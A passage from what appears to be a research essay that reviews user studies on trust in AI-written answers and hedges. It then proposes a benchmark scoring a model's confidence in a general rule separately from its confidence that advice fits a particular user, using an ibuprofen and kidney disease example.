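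The psychologist Bertram Forer published the classic experiment on apparent personalization in 1949. He gave 39 students what they took to be individual personality descriptions and asked how well the descriptions fit. The average rating was about 4.3 out of 5, but every student had received the same text. Forer's sentences were vague enough to suit almost anyone, unlike specific advice such as "take two tablets with food." Still, the students were judging fit rather than truth, and they judged it badly even on the subject they knew best, themselves.

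### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They had 301 people in the US each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers took the models' confidence from token probabilities and did not show it to the participants.

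In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations as the models normally wrote them and overestimated the models' accuracy. Their expected calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29. The choice of questions may have inflated this figure. They covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot would guess too high.

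That doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' hidden confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers scored 0.59 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance). People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of explanations. They began with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure," and came in a long version, a short version or a version with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty and with length. Long explanations inspired more confidence than short ones, and the data were 25 times more likely under that hypothesis than if length made no difference. The evidence that short explanations inspired more confidence than answers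 without reasons was stronger still. But longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, a measure of that ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which a reader happened to see "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "I am sure" when it was high, and so on. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The simulation reused existing ratings, so no readers used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

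Matched wording helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could learn that an answer was doubtful but didn't have the knowledge to replace it with a better one.

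A kidney patient asking about ibuprofen is in a different position, because she has information that the model lacks. Matching the wording to the model's confidence in the general claim could make her situation worse. The model is almost certain that ibuprofen relieves back pain, so it would write "I am sure." She would then have good reason to believe the general claim and no new reason to wonder about her kidneys. To help her, the wording would have to reflect the model's confidence that the advice fits her.

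### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied readers who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers. The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

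| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's own figures don't support its conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust. False trust, as the researchers define it, was highest among people who saw no explanation. Seeing only an argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but raised acceptance of right ones by nearly 14. The researchers' preferred format, with arguments on both sides, reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers,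 so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

Participants who found a reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People who felt they understood the model's reasoning thus tended to trust its answers more and judge them somewhat less accurately, though they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

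A larger experiment found clearer effects. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system answered half of the questions incorrectly. Its replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

When participants saw only an answer, they agreed with 67% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised both figures, to 78% and 83%. Adding sources instead of an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. The sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources chatbots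 cite. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that most South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures showing that about half do. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent. So readers catch some errors when the evidence is in the text. Advice that doesn't suit the reader usually contains no contradiction, because the fact that conflicts with it isn't in the text.

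The most worrying result for advice is that participants were less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question when a right answer came with an explanation. They said they would ask one 71% of the time when the answer had no explanation or sources, 28% with an explanation, and 13% with both. Some of this drop is reasonable, because a bare "yes" leaves more to ask about. But a follow-up also gives the user a chance to mention a prescription, or the model a chance to ask about one, and a reply that seems complete makes that less likely.

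### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' replies to real patients' questions on a telemedicine site with GPT-3's replies to the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI replies. Members of the public then read a mix of good AI replies, poor AI replies and doctors' replies in three experiments with about 100 people each.

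Participants in the first experiment could not tell who had written a reply and guessed right about half the time. In the second, without knowing the source, participants called 95% of the accurate AI replies valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. They rated their willingness to follow the advice at 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 out of 5, respectively, but these differences could be due to chance.

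Some of these "inaccurate" replies may have been incomplete rather than false, because a reply went into the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse. GPT-3 is also several generations old. The result that probably still applies best to newer models is that the public rated doubtful replies about as highly as doctors' replies.

This study also comes closest to measuring fluency in medical advice. People found the AI replies easier to understand, rating them 4.5 or higher out of 5, while the doctors' replies averaged 3.97. Yet the replies didn't differ significantly in word count or on a standard readability formula. The published examples suggest that the doctors' replies were harder to understand because some were typed in haste, with misspellings and broken sentences. Since the content also differed, the study can't show how much of the trust came from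 polished writing. That would require giving readers the same advice in a clean version and a clumsy one.

### What a hedge changes

The wording of a hedge can strongly affect whether readers rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a trivia task in which people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's."

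Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. It never hedged for one of these groups. For the other two, it hedged a random half of its replies, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

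| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and improved accuracy by about 9 points, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. This only raised their accuracy to roughly that of people who searched for themselves without AI. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

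The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the study doesn't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear." When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged replies within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 85% to 71%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 80% to 73%. The clearest difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid such hedges.

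Hedges seem to work partly by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching is a good way to check a doubtful fact but a less reliable way to judge whether advice fits the user. It can also raise confidence without improving answers. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) describes four tasks in which people used web search or a chatbot. Their confidence rose on all four, but on two, fewer people had the right answer afterwards than before.

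Expressing doubt is more useful when it concerns a particular detail. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool gave unreliable information about a product's cargo space. Highlighting the low-confidence figure more than doubled the share of people who made the right choice and made people more likely to ask about it. Stating a condition such as "not if you have kidney disease" could similarly help people notice when advice doesn't fit them.

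### How people handle different doubts

Mei, Liu and colleagues studied what people do once they have a doubt (*U-Lens*, July 2026). They interviewed 12 daily users of AI, average age 23, who marked whatever seemed uncertain in long AI-written texts about people, events and scientific ideas.

The remedy depended on the kind of doubt. People usually wanted to search the web to check a suspicious date or name. They preferred to ask the model to explain a vague statement or an unfamiliar term. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they would compare it with another model's version, have the model rewrite it, or abandon it. They left minor doubts alone. These remedies address doubts about the text or the world. The texts were not advice, so nobody needed to tell the model anything about themselves.

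The researchers then built U-Lens, a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a text, explains each doubt and suggests a remedy. Eighteen people checked AI-written text before passing it to a teammate, both with U-Lens and with labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They could make five checks per text. On average, they used 1.75 checks on error-free statements with the labels and 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes with U-Lens, compared with 29 with the labels. Their verdicts on the statements they checked were right 73% of the time with U-Lens and 63% with the labels, but this difference was not significant in so small a group.

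Thirteen of the 18 said the tool pointed out details they would normally have assumed were correct. One, faced with an unfamiliar astronomy text, "did not know which things were actually worth checking" without it. The same person admitted they would never have verified a sentence the tool left unmarked. A list of the facts that matter for a piece of advice could likewise remind a reader about their blood thinner but, if it left out antidepressants, reassure someone who takes sertraline.

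### Handing over the decision

A reader can also follow advice without judging it. In *LLMs as Oracles* (September 2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues studied how often people ask AI to interpret a situation, pass judgment, make a decision or write a personal message for them. They count asking "what should I do this evening?" as handing over the decision, but not asking for options.

In a preregistered experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a partner they believed was either an AI or another participant. The partner was always one of three recent AI models, even when it played a human. People handed over judgment in 20% of their messages to the supposed AI and 11% of their messages to the supposed human. The model may have written differently when playing a human, so beliefs about AI may not account for the whole difference.

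Such requests also seem to be becoming more common. Fifty-two people donated about 141,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, and the share of messages in which they handed judgment to the AI rose steadily. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind of request they made most often, and 23 thought they were using AI more than they would like. These were heavy users willing to donate their chat histories, so they don't represent the public.

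Cheng and colleagues trained small models to leave more of the judgment to users. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions but scored lower on an automated measure of quality. In a comparison of replies, 200 people preferred the original models' more directive ones, but chose the retrained models' replies as more likely to help them develop their own interpretation. This supports the earlier suspicion that training on people's immediate preferences discourages the questions that would reveal whether advice fits the user.

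### Belief that advice is true and belief that it fits

These studies are often cited together as evidence that people trust AI too much, but they measured different things.

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Truth or fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 | Estimated probability that the answer is correct | Truth |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 | Whether the reader accepts the answer as correct | Truth |
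| Kim and colleagues, explanations and sources | 308 | The reader's own answer and confidence | Truth |
| Kim and colleagues, hedges | 404 | The reader's own answer, confidence and trust | Truth |
| Shekar and colleagues | About 300 | Validity, trust and willingness to follow the advice | Truth, and fit for an imagined patient |
| Mei and colleagues | 12 and 18 | Which statements seem doubtful and what to do about them | Truth |
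| Cheng and colleagues | 520 and 52 | What people ask the AI to do | Neither |

Willingness to follow advice comes closest to measuring whether readers think it fits them, since a person might reject advice that is true but wrong for them. However, participants in that study imagined someone else's illness, so they had no medical history of their own to compare with the reply. Length and smooth explanations plausibly make readers more likely to believe that advice fits them, as well as that it is true, but no result in the table tests this.

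### Certainty about an average

Even a reader who thinks carefully about uncertainty may confuse certainty about a rule with certainty about their own case. Suppose a trial of 20,000 people finds that a painkiller reduces pain by an average of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pain varies between people). In a trial that large, the margin of error is only about 0.03, so the average benefit is beyond serious doubt. But if pain follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person who took the drug has only a 56% chance of being in less pain than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

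People tend to confuse how precisely an average is known with how much individual outcomes vary. In 2020, Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman showed people the results of a treatment with either a narrow interval for the average or a much wider interval for individual outcomes. Those who saw the narrow interval overestimated the benefit and were willing to pay more for the treatment. In 2023, Sam Zhang and colleagues found a similar error among medical professionals, data scientists and academics, so training in statistics does not do much to prevent it.

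These readers were looking at graphs rather than chatbot replies, but "studies clearly show that ibuprofen relieves back pain" could lead to the same mistake. "Clearly" describes the evidence about the average effect, and readers can easily take it to mean that the drug will work for them. Showing the spread of outcomes would correct that impression, but it wouldn't tell the kidney patient where in the spread she falls, because the spread combines chance with differences between people.

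### Can users judge fit themselves?

One could argue that none of this matters much for fit. Users can't check a model's claims about pharmacology, but they know their own lives far better than any model does. On this view, the model should get the facts right and let users decide whether the advice suits them, which also respects their privacy and their right to choose.

This is often correct. A user who has flown home to California will immediately reject a suggestion for takeaway food in Singapore. Someone weighing a job offer knows how much they hate commuting, and someone who is allergic to ibuprofen probably knows to avoid it. In each case, the user knows the fact and knows that it matters. The same is usually true of goals and preferences, so the argument is strongest for the things a model would find hardest to learn on its own.

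It is weakest where the connection between the fact and the advice is technical. To notice that ibuprofen is a bad idea, the kidney patient has to know she has kidney disease, know that the drug can harm kidneys, and think of this while her back hurts. The first is knowledge about her life, but the second is knowledge about the world, the kind that people ask chatbots for. Most patients in the Kidney Care UK survey didn't know about the risk to kidneys before their diagnosis.

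Suppose that 80 of 100 people with kidney disease know their diagnosis, and that a quarter of those 80 know it matters when taking ibuprofen. Without a warning, 20 of the 100 would catch the problem. If the reply included "ask a doctor first if you have kidney disease," and everyone read and understood it, 80 would. The other 20 don't know they have the disease and would need a blood test to find out, however the reply was worded. A smoother or more confident reply wouldn't help the 60 who know their diagnosis but not its relevance, and it might lead a few of the 20 who would have caught the problem to doubt what they know.

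The studies by Kempermann, Bean and their colleagues suggest that people recognize relevant facts on a list more readily than they think of them unprompted. So the argument needs amending, because users can judge whether advice fits them when someone tells them which facts to check.

Supplying those facts makes a reply longer, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer whether or not it was right. A paragraph of careful conditions might therefore reassure readers who skim it, including those to whom the advice doesn't apply. Any new experiment on how stated conditions affect readers would have to compare them with other text of the same length.

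## A test that scores claim confidence and fit confidence separately

To test whether a model can distinguish doubt about a general rule from doubt about whether advice fits a user, researchers could ask it for a probability for each and score the two separately. They would score claim confidence against whether the rule is true, and fit confidence against whether experts think the advice suits the person described. Nobody appears to have run the whole test, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

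Matsnev's agents already report two numbers, one for gaps in the user's request and one for the next action. But he judged the first mainly by whether the agents asked for clarification at the right times, which depended on the threshold he set for asking. When he raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on household tasks, GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while DeepSeek-v3.2's rose from 0.72 to 0.88. The same number evidently meant different things in the two models, which is a good reason to score the number directly.

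Litvak and Liu listed in advance the personal facts that could make advice unsafe. But they use "calibration" to mean a judge's rating from 1 to 5 of how personal a reply is, which doesn't compare probabilities with results. Nazzal varied the strength of the evidence for a diagnosis separately from whether details were clear, conflicting or missing. His model gave one confidence figure and a yes-or-no answer on whether it needed more information. That answer was right in all 45 trials with missing details and in 84% of trials overall, so even a small model could report missing information separately from its confidence.

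### What an item contains

An item starts with a question, such as "Should I take ibuprofen for my sore back?", and a fixed piece of advice, such as "Yes, take one or two 200 mg tablets with food." It also needs:

1. The general rule behind the advice, with a reference answer. In this case the rule is that ibuprofen relieves back pain, and the answer is "true."
2. Two to four decision-changing facts, such as kidney disease, pregnancy and use of blood thinners, with the share of the population that has each combination.
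3. Verdicts from several experts on whether the advice suits a person with each combination, supposing that the rule is true.

Three yes-or-no facts produce eight user profiles and four produce sixteen, so a longer list would soon give the experts too many profiles to handle. The rates have to cover combinations of facts because the facts often occur together. For example, older people are more likely to have kidney disease and also more likely to take blood thinners.

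The experts assume that the rule is true because fit confidence is based on the same assumption. The assumption also lets them give a verdict on every profile even when the rule is false. They should judge only whether the advice is right for the person, not how much harm a mistake would do. Combining the two made the ratings in the Kempermann study hard to interpret.

Researchers should supply the advice, because they can't collect verdicts in advance on advice the model has yet to write. A model may also be too confident in advice it wrote itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in one presented as the user's, and finds that models are overconfident in their own answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) points to a similar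 problem. Fixed advice avoids this overconfidence but may make a chatbot look better than it is, since in ordinary use the chatbot would be judging its own advice. Researchers could check this by having experts read the model's own advice on a small number of items.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept their questions private and wrote them without a language model, so that no model could have seen them in training. The same precaution makes sense for these items, but they would cost far more to produce. A hundred items with eight profiles each and ten experts would require 8,000 verdicts.

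### Crossing the user with the rule

Researchers independently vary whether they supply the user's profile and whether the rule is well established or hard to know. In each of the four combinations, they ask for claim confidence and fit confidence.

A hard rule still needs a known answer, so a question about life on Europa wouldn't work. A trial result published after the model's training ended would work, and so would a finding that few texts mention. About half of the hard rules should be false, or a model could score well by agreeing with all of them.

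Everything about the user has to stay the same when the rule changes, and both rules should be about the same treatment. If the easy rule were about ibuprofen and the hard one about a blood pressure drug, different personal facts would matter, and fit confidence ought to change. As an invented example, suppose researchers recently tested whether ibuprofen relieves morning back pain better when people take it at bedtime instead of at breakfast. A model could probably only guess the result, but kidney disease would matter as much for a bedtime dose as for any other.

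The table uses the earlier invented figures to show what an ideal model might say. It treats all the facts that would change the decision as one contraindication, which 15% of the people asking have.

| What the model knows about the user | Established rule: claim, fit | Hard rule: claim, fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99%, 82% | 60%, 82% |
| No contraindication | 99%, 95% | 60%, 95% |
| A contraindication | 99%, 10% | 60%, 10% |

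Withholding the profile should change only fit confidence, and switching to the harder rule should change only claim confidence. But the *average* fit confidence should stay the same with and without the profile, because small increases for most askers cancel large decreases for the rest. Researchers who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the profile. They need to measure the absolute change for each profile, which averages about 22 points for this ideal model.

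They could also reveal the profile in steps. Litvak and Liu did this with Claude Sonnet 4, supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the information about a person. In the proposed test, adding the kidney diagnosis should change fit confidence sharply, while adding the user's job should change it very little. If fit confidence rose a little with every added fact, the model would be responding to the amount of information instead of its content.

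Some items, like the heat wrap in the earlier example, should have no facts that would change the decision. A model that lowers its fit confidence whenever it lacks a profile would do well on the ibuprofen item but lose points on these items.

### A score for movement in the wrong number

A model could pass both predictions about the number that should move without separating the two kinds of doubt. Suppose it answers both questions with the probability that the rule is true and the advice also suits the user. When the rule gets harder, its "claim confidence" correctly falls from 81% to 49%. When the profile reveals a contraindication, its "fit confidence" correctly falls from 81% to 10%. In each case, the fault appears only in the other number, which falls just as far.

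de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call this the "Total Uncertainty Trap." They studied classifiers for images, tables of data and brain signals, which estimate separately how much uncertainty comes from noise and how much from missing knowledge. They varied missing knowledge by training on between 1% and 100% of the data, and noise by scrambling between 0% and 100% of the labels. A good estimate had to follow its own kind of uncertainty and stay still when the other kind changed. Most methods could do the first, but none did the second consistently.

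Their score is based on correlations, which are more informative when each factor has many levels. With only two levels, it is simpler to compare how far the numbers move. A *cross-talk score* can be defined for each manipulation:

cross-talk from context = movement in claim confidence / movement in fit confidence

cross-talk from the rule = movement in fit confidence / movement in claim confidence

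Movement is the average absolute change across items and profiles, with profiles weighted by how common they are. A score of 0 means the number that should have stayed the same did not change, and a score of 1 means it moved as much as the number that should have changed. The model that gives one combined figure for both questions scores 1 on each.

Stated confidence also varies for reasons unrelated to the test. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models gave the same piece of reasoning higher confidence, on average, when the prompt contained additional context. Researchers should measure how far each number moves when they add an irrelevant profile of the same length, and subtract that movement before calculating cross-talk. Suppose a relevant profile moves fit confidence by 22 points and claim confidence by 5, and an irrelevant one moves each by 2. The cross-talk from context is then (5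 − 2)/(22 − 2), or 0.15. To control for changes to the rule, researchers would replace one well-established rule with another about the same treatment.

It is better to report the two scores separately than to average them, because one score can reflect both kinds of uncertainty while the other reflects only its own. De Jong and colleagues found this in classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of images. The estimate of noise had a correlation of 0.947 with errors caused by too little training data, but the estimate of missing knowledge had a correlation of only 0.015 with errors caused by scrambled labels.

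When a model gives advice, the direction of the error affects what it does next. If fit confidence falls because the rule is hard, the model may ask about the user's kidneys when it should be looking for trial evidence. If claim confidence falls because the user's profile is missing, the model may search for more evidence about a drug that is already well understood.

Cross-talk is undefined for a model that never changes either number, because there is no movement to divide by. Researchers should therefore also report how far the number that should have changed moved, and score its accuracy.

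### Two models that both say 82%

The Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and a result of 1 or 0, can measure that accuracy for each number separately. Scoring claim confidence is straightforward. A model that gives a hard rule a 60% chance of being true scores 0.16 if the rule is true and 0.36 if it is false.

The earlier ibuprofen rates can serve as expert votes for testing fit confidence. Suppose 19 out of 20 experts approve the advice for people without a contraindication, and two out of 20 approve it for people with one. Two models receive the question without a profile, and both give a fit confidence of 82% (82.25% before rounding). The researchers score that figure against every vote for every profile, weighting the profiles by how common they are, which gives both models a score of 0.146.

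The researchers then supply the profile. One model's figure changes to 95% or 10%, depending on the profile, while the other's stays at 82%.

| Profile | Share of askers | Score of the model that stays at 82% | Score of the model that updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contraindication | 85% | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| A contraindication | 15% | 0.612 | 0.090 |
| Weighted average | | 0.146 | 0.054 |

Both models are still calibrated on average, so the difference between them appears only when they receive the profile.

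The model that updates scores 0.092 better than the one that stays at 82%, which matches the applicability uncertainty calculated earlier. Both models lose the same amount to disagreement among the experts, but the one that stays at 82% also loses the squared difference between 82% and each group's true rate. That loss is 0.522 for people with a contraindication and 0.016 for everyone else, a weighted average of 0.092. Because 82% is the average of the true rates, this weighted average is also their variance.

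The drop equals the applicability uncertainty only if the model is calibrated both with and without the profile. Suppose a model gives 99% without the profile and the correct 95% or 10% with it. Its score falls from 0.174 to 0.054, a drop of 0.120, but 0.028 of that comes from correcting its original overconfidence. If another model gives the correct 82% without the profile but 99% or 40% with it, its score falls by only 0.077, because it lowers its confidence too little when there is a contraindication. Researchers should therefore compare both scores with the best possible ones, 0.146 without the profile and 0.054 with it, instead of reporting only the drop.

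Averages can also make a dangerous error look minor. A model that assumes every user is healthy and states 95% confidence when it has no profile scores 0.162, only 0.016 worse than the best possible score. In Nazzal's study, the overall calibration error was 0.151, but in one group of cases the model was right 44% of the time while stating 73% confidence. Reporting results for each profile would reveal such failures.

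A measure from Tahermazandarani and colleagues would also help. It is the share of all answers that are wrong and given with confidence above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 80%, the model whose confidence stays at 82% makes this error in 18% of cases, and the model that updates makes it in 4%.

### Sampling when stated numbers are poor

Some models can't state their confidence accurately enough for this test. Cacioli reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters express near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Researchers could instead ask such a model 50 times whether the rule is true and use the share of "yes" answers as its claim confidence. They could estimate fit confidence the same way, by asking whether the advice suits the person described.

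This works less well without a profile. Even a model that estimates the odds correctly may output "yes" all 50 times, because "yes" is the best single answer when the advice suits most people. Its fit confidence would then be 100% instead of 82%.

Clarification ensembling, the method of Hou and colleagues, would avoid this problem if researchers drew user profiles at the population rates. A model that judged every profile well would then average 82%. But the researchers, not the model, would have thought of kidney disease, so the result would show only that the model can use the fact. To test whether the model allows for facts it doesn't have, researchers would need to have it write the profiles itself.

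van Buuren offers a way to summarise the effect of context on sampled answers. His "resolution ratio" is the share of the original entropy that disappears when the model receives the context. In his reading test, the full paragraph removed 81% of it. For the ibuprofen item, the right figure is 53%, the share of the entropy that comes from the missing profile. A much lower ratio would suggest that the model was making too little use of the profile, and a much higher one that it treated the profile as settling cases on which experts still disagree.

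Sampling also adds error. If a model's true rate of "yes" answers is 82%, estimating it from ten answers worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.015, almost as much as assuming that everyone is healthy. With 50 answers, the penalty is 0.003. Van Buuren made a separate call for each answer, because answers generated in one batch may be more alike.

Sampling doesn't prevent cross-talk either. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) measured how much ten sampled answers varied before and after a question was clarified. The variation fell most for ambiguous questions, but it also fell modestly when the problem was a gap in the model's knowledge, because the extra text helped the model understand the question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 14 uncertainty measures, several of them based on sampling, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All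 14 were worse at identifying wrong answers when the questions were ambiguous, by 0.05 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If a model can state reasonable numbers, asking for them takes less computation than sampling and is probably no less accurate.

### Disputed verdicts and uncertain rates

Experts will disagree about some profiles. One doctor may accept three days of ibuprofen for a person with mild kidney disease, and another may not. The simplest remedy is to keep every vote, as in the worked example. A majority verdict would turn 95% and 10% into 100% and 0%. The total variance would then be 0.128, all of it from the missing profile, compared with 63% when researchers keep every vote. The advice would therefore seem to depend more on the listed facts than the experts believe. If the votes on a profile are nearly even, researchers should also check whether the description is too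 vague, since "kidney disease" covers both mild and severe illness.

The population rates may be wrong for the people who ask. Kidney patients whose doctors have warned them about ibuprofen may never ask a chatbot the question, while older people may ask it more often because they have more back pain. The score is not very sensitive to this. If 25% of real askers had a contraindication instead of 15%, the right figure without a profile would be 74%, and a model that gave 82% would lose only 0.007. A larger error could still change the ranking of models with similar scores.

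Researchers could remove much of this problem by telling the model which population the asker comes from, for example "a randomly chosen adult in the United States." The model and the answer key would then refer to the same people. But the test would be less like ordinary use, where nobody supplies such a description. A second version could therefore estimate the rates from the records of people who have asked similar questions and agreed to share their records.

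### Factual gaps inside fit confidence

A more basic objection is that fit confidence also depends on facts about the world. Estimating fit requires knowing that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease and, without a profile, how common the disease is among askers. A model that lacks the first fact may give 95% for everyone and score 0.162 with or without the profile. The gap in medical knowledge causes this result, even though it looks like a failure to consider the user.

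Running the same item with the drug label in the prompt would help separate the two explanations. If the model then gives 10% for the kidney patient, it was missing the warning. If it still gives 95%, it has both the warning and the diagnosis but failed to connect them. Another version could include the population rates, to test whether the model can combine them correctly when it doesn't have to estimate them.

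Even with these extra versions, fit confidence depends on more than the user. But they show how much of the error would disappear if the model had better reference material, which helps a developer decide whether to improve the model's search or the questions it asks users.

### Prompts that reveal too much

Asking a model how likely its advice is to suit someone is a hint that it might not. Matsnev's prompt goes much further by telling the agent to be "meticulous" and to consider whether "a real user genuinely" would be satisfied with any valid option. A model that does well with this prompt may never think about missing information in an ordinary conversation.

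The wording should therefore be neutral and the same in every cell. No conversation should contain versions both with and without the profile, since the contrast would reveal what the researchers had changed. The heat wrap items would show whether the model lowers its fit confidence simply because of the question. Another control could reuse the warnings about incomplete details that Tahermazandarani and colleagues added to their questions. If such a warning lowered fit confidence for a complete profile, the model would be reacting to the wording.

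The test needs more than one neutral wording. Ghosh and colleagues note that most benchmarks use a single prompt template and assume that rephrasing it would not change the measure, an assumption their own results contradict. With three wordings, two rules, eight profiles plus a version without one, and separate calls for claim confidence and fit confidence, a hundred items would take 10,800 calls per model, whereas ConfidenceBench needed 600. The replies are short, so the expert verdicts would probably still cost more than the calls.

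### When one number influences the other

If a model gives both numbers in one reply, the first can affect the second. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) makes this point about asking for several estimates at once. Matsnev had his agents assess the request before choosing an action so that the first judgment could influence the second. That may be sensible for an agent, but in this test it could create a link between the two numbers that wouldn't otherwise exist.

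Asking for claim confidence and fit confidence in separate calls would prevent the first score from influencing the second. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* used a separate call to ask for confidence after the model had answered. Researchers could also ask for both scores in one reply, in each order, and compare the results with those from separate calls. The difference would show how much of the influence between the scores comes from asking for them together.

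A model may also overlook the words "supposing the rule is true." The hard rule makes this easy to detect. If claim confidence is 60% and fit confidence falls from 82% to about 49%, the model has probably multiplied 82% by 60% and reported the overall probability. Adding a short example on an unrelated subject might correct this, and researchers should try that before concluding that the model can't separate the two kinds of doubt.

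Outside the test, claim confidence and fit confidence may be related for good reasons. New drugs, for example, often have both weaker evidence and less information about who should avoid them. De Jong and colleagues prove that if two kinds of uncertainty go together in the data, valid estimates of them must go together too. A correlation between claim and fit confidence in ordinary conversations would therefore not be evidence of cross-talk. The main reason for using matched items is that crossing the rule with the profile removes this connection.

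### Facts that the list leaves out

The model may account for a relevant fact that the researchers didn't list. If they listed kidney disease, pregnancy and blood thinners, a model might correctly lower its fit confidence because many people take sertraline, and it would lose points.

When researchers supply a profile, they can close the gap by adding that the person has no other illnesses and takes no other medicines, as long as the experts judge the same description. Without a profile, they can include an "other" category with its own rate and verdicts. They could also ask the model afterwards to list the facts it used, then pass any new ones to the experts. If the experts agreed that sertraline mattered, the researchers would add it to the item and rescore every model, including those that hadn't mentioned it.

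## Testing the written advice and the reader's judgment of fit

A model can give accurate figures for its claim confidence and fit confidence when researchers ask for them, then write a reply that reflects neither. Most people never ask for a probability, so they see only the reply. If someone asks about ibuprofen for a sore back and the model answers, "Yes, take one or two 200 mg tablets with food," they can't tell that its fit confidence is 82%.

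Two further measurements are still proposals. The first would score the conditions and questions in the written reply, and the second would test whether readers can tell if the advice suits them. Researchers have already used most of the parts of these measurements for other purposes.

### Recall and precision of conditions

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) scores models on the conditions they attach to answers about British government policy. In one example, a widow asks whether she can get a payment towards her husband's funeral. The answer is yes if she is arranging the funeral in the UK, which her question doesn't mention. The model has to return the answer with every condition the question leaves open, and it loses points for missing or unnecessary conditions.

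The same approach could work for advice. Experts would list the decision-changing facts for a question, and researchers would compare the reply with the list:

recall = facts on the list that the reply uses, asks about or states as conditions / all facts on the list

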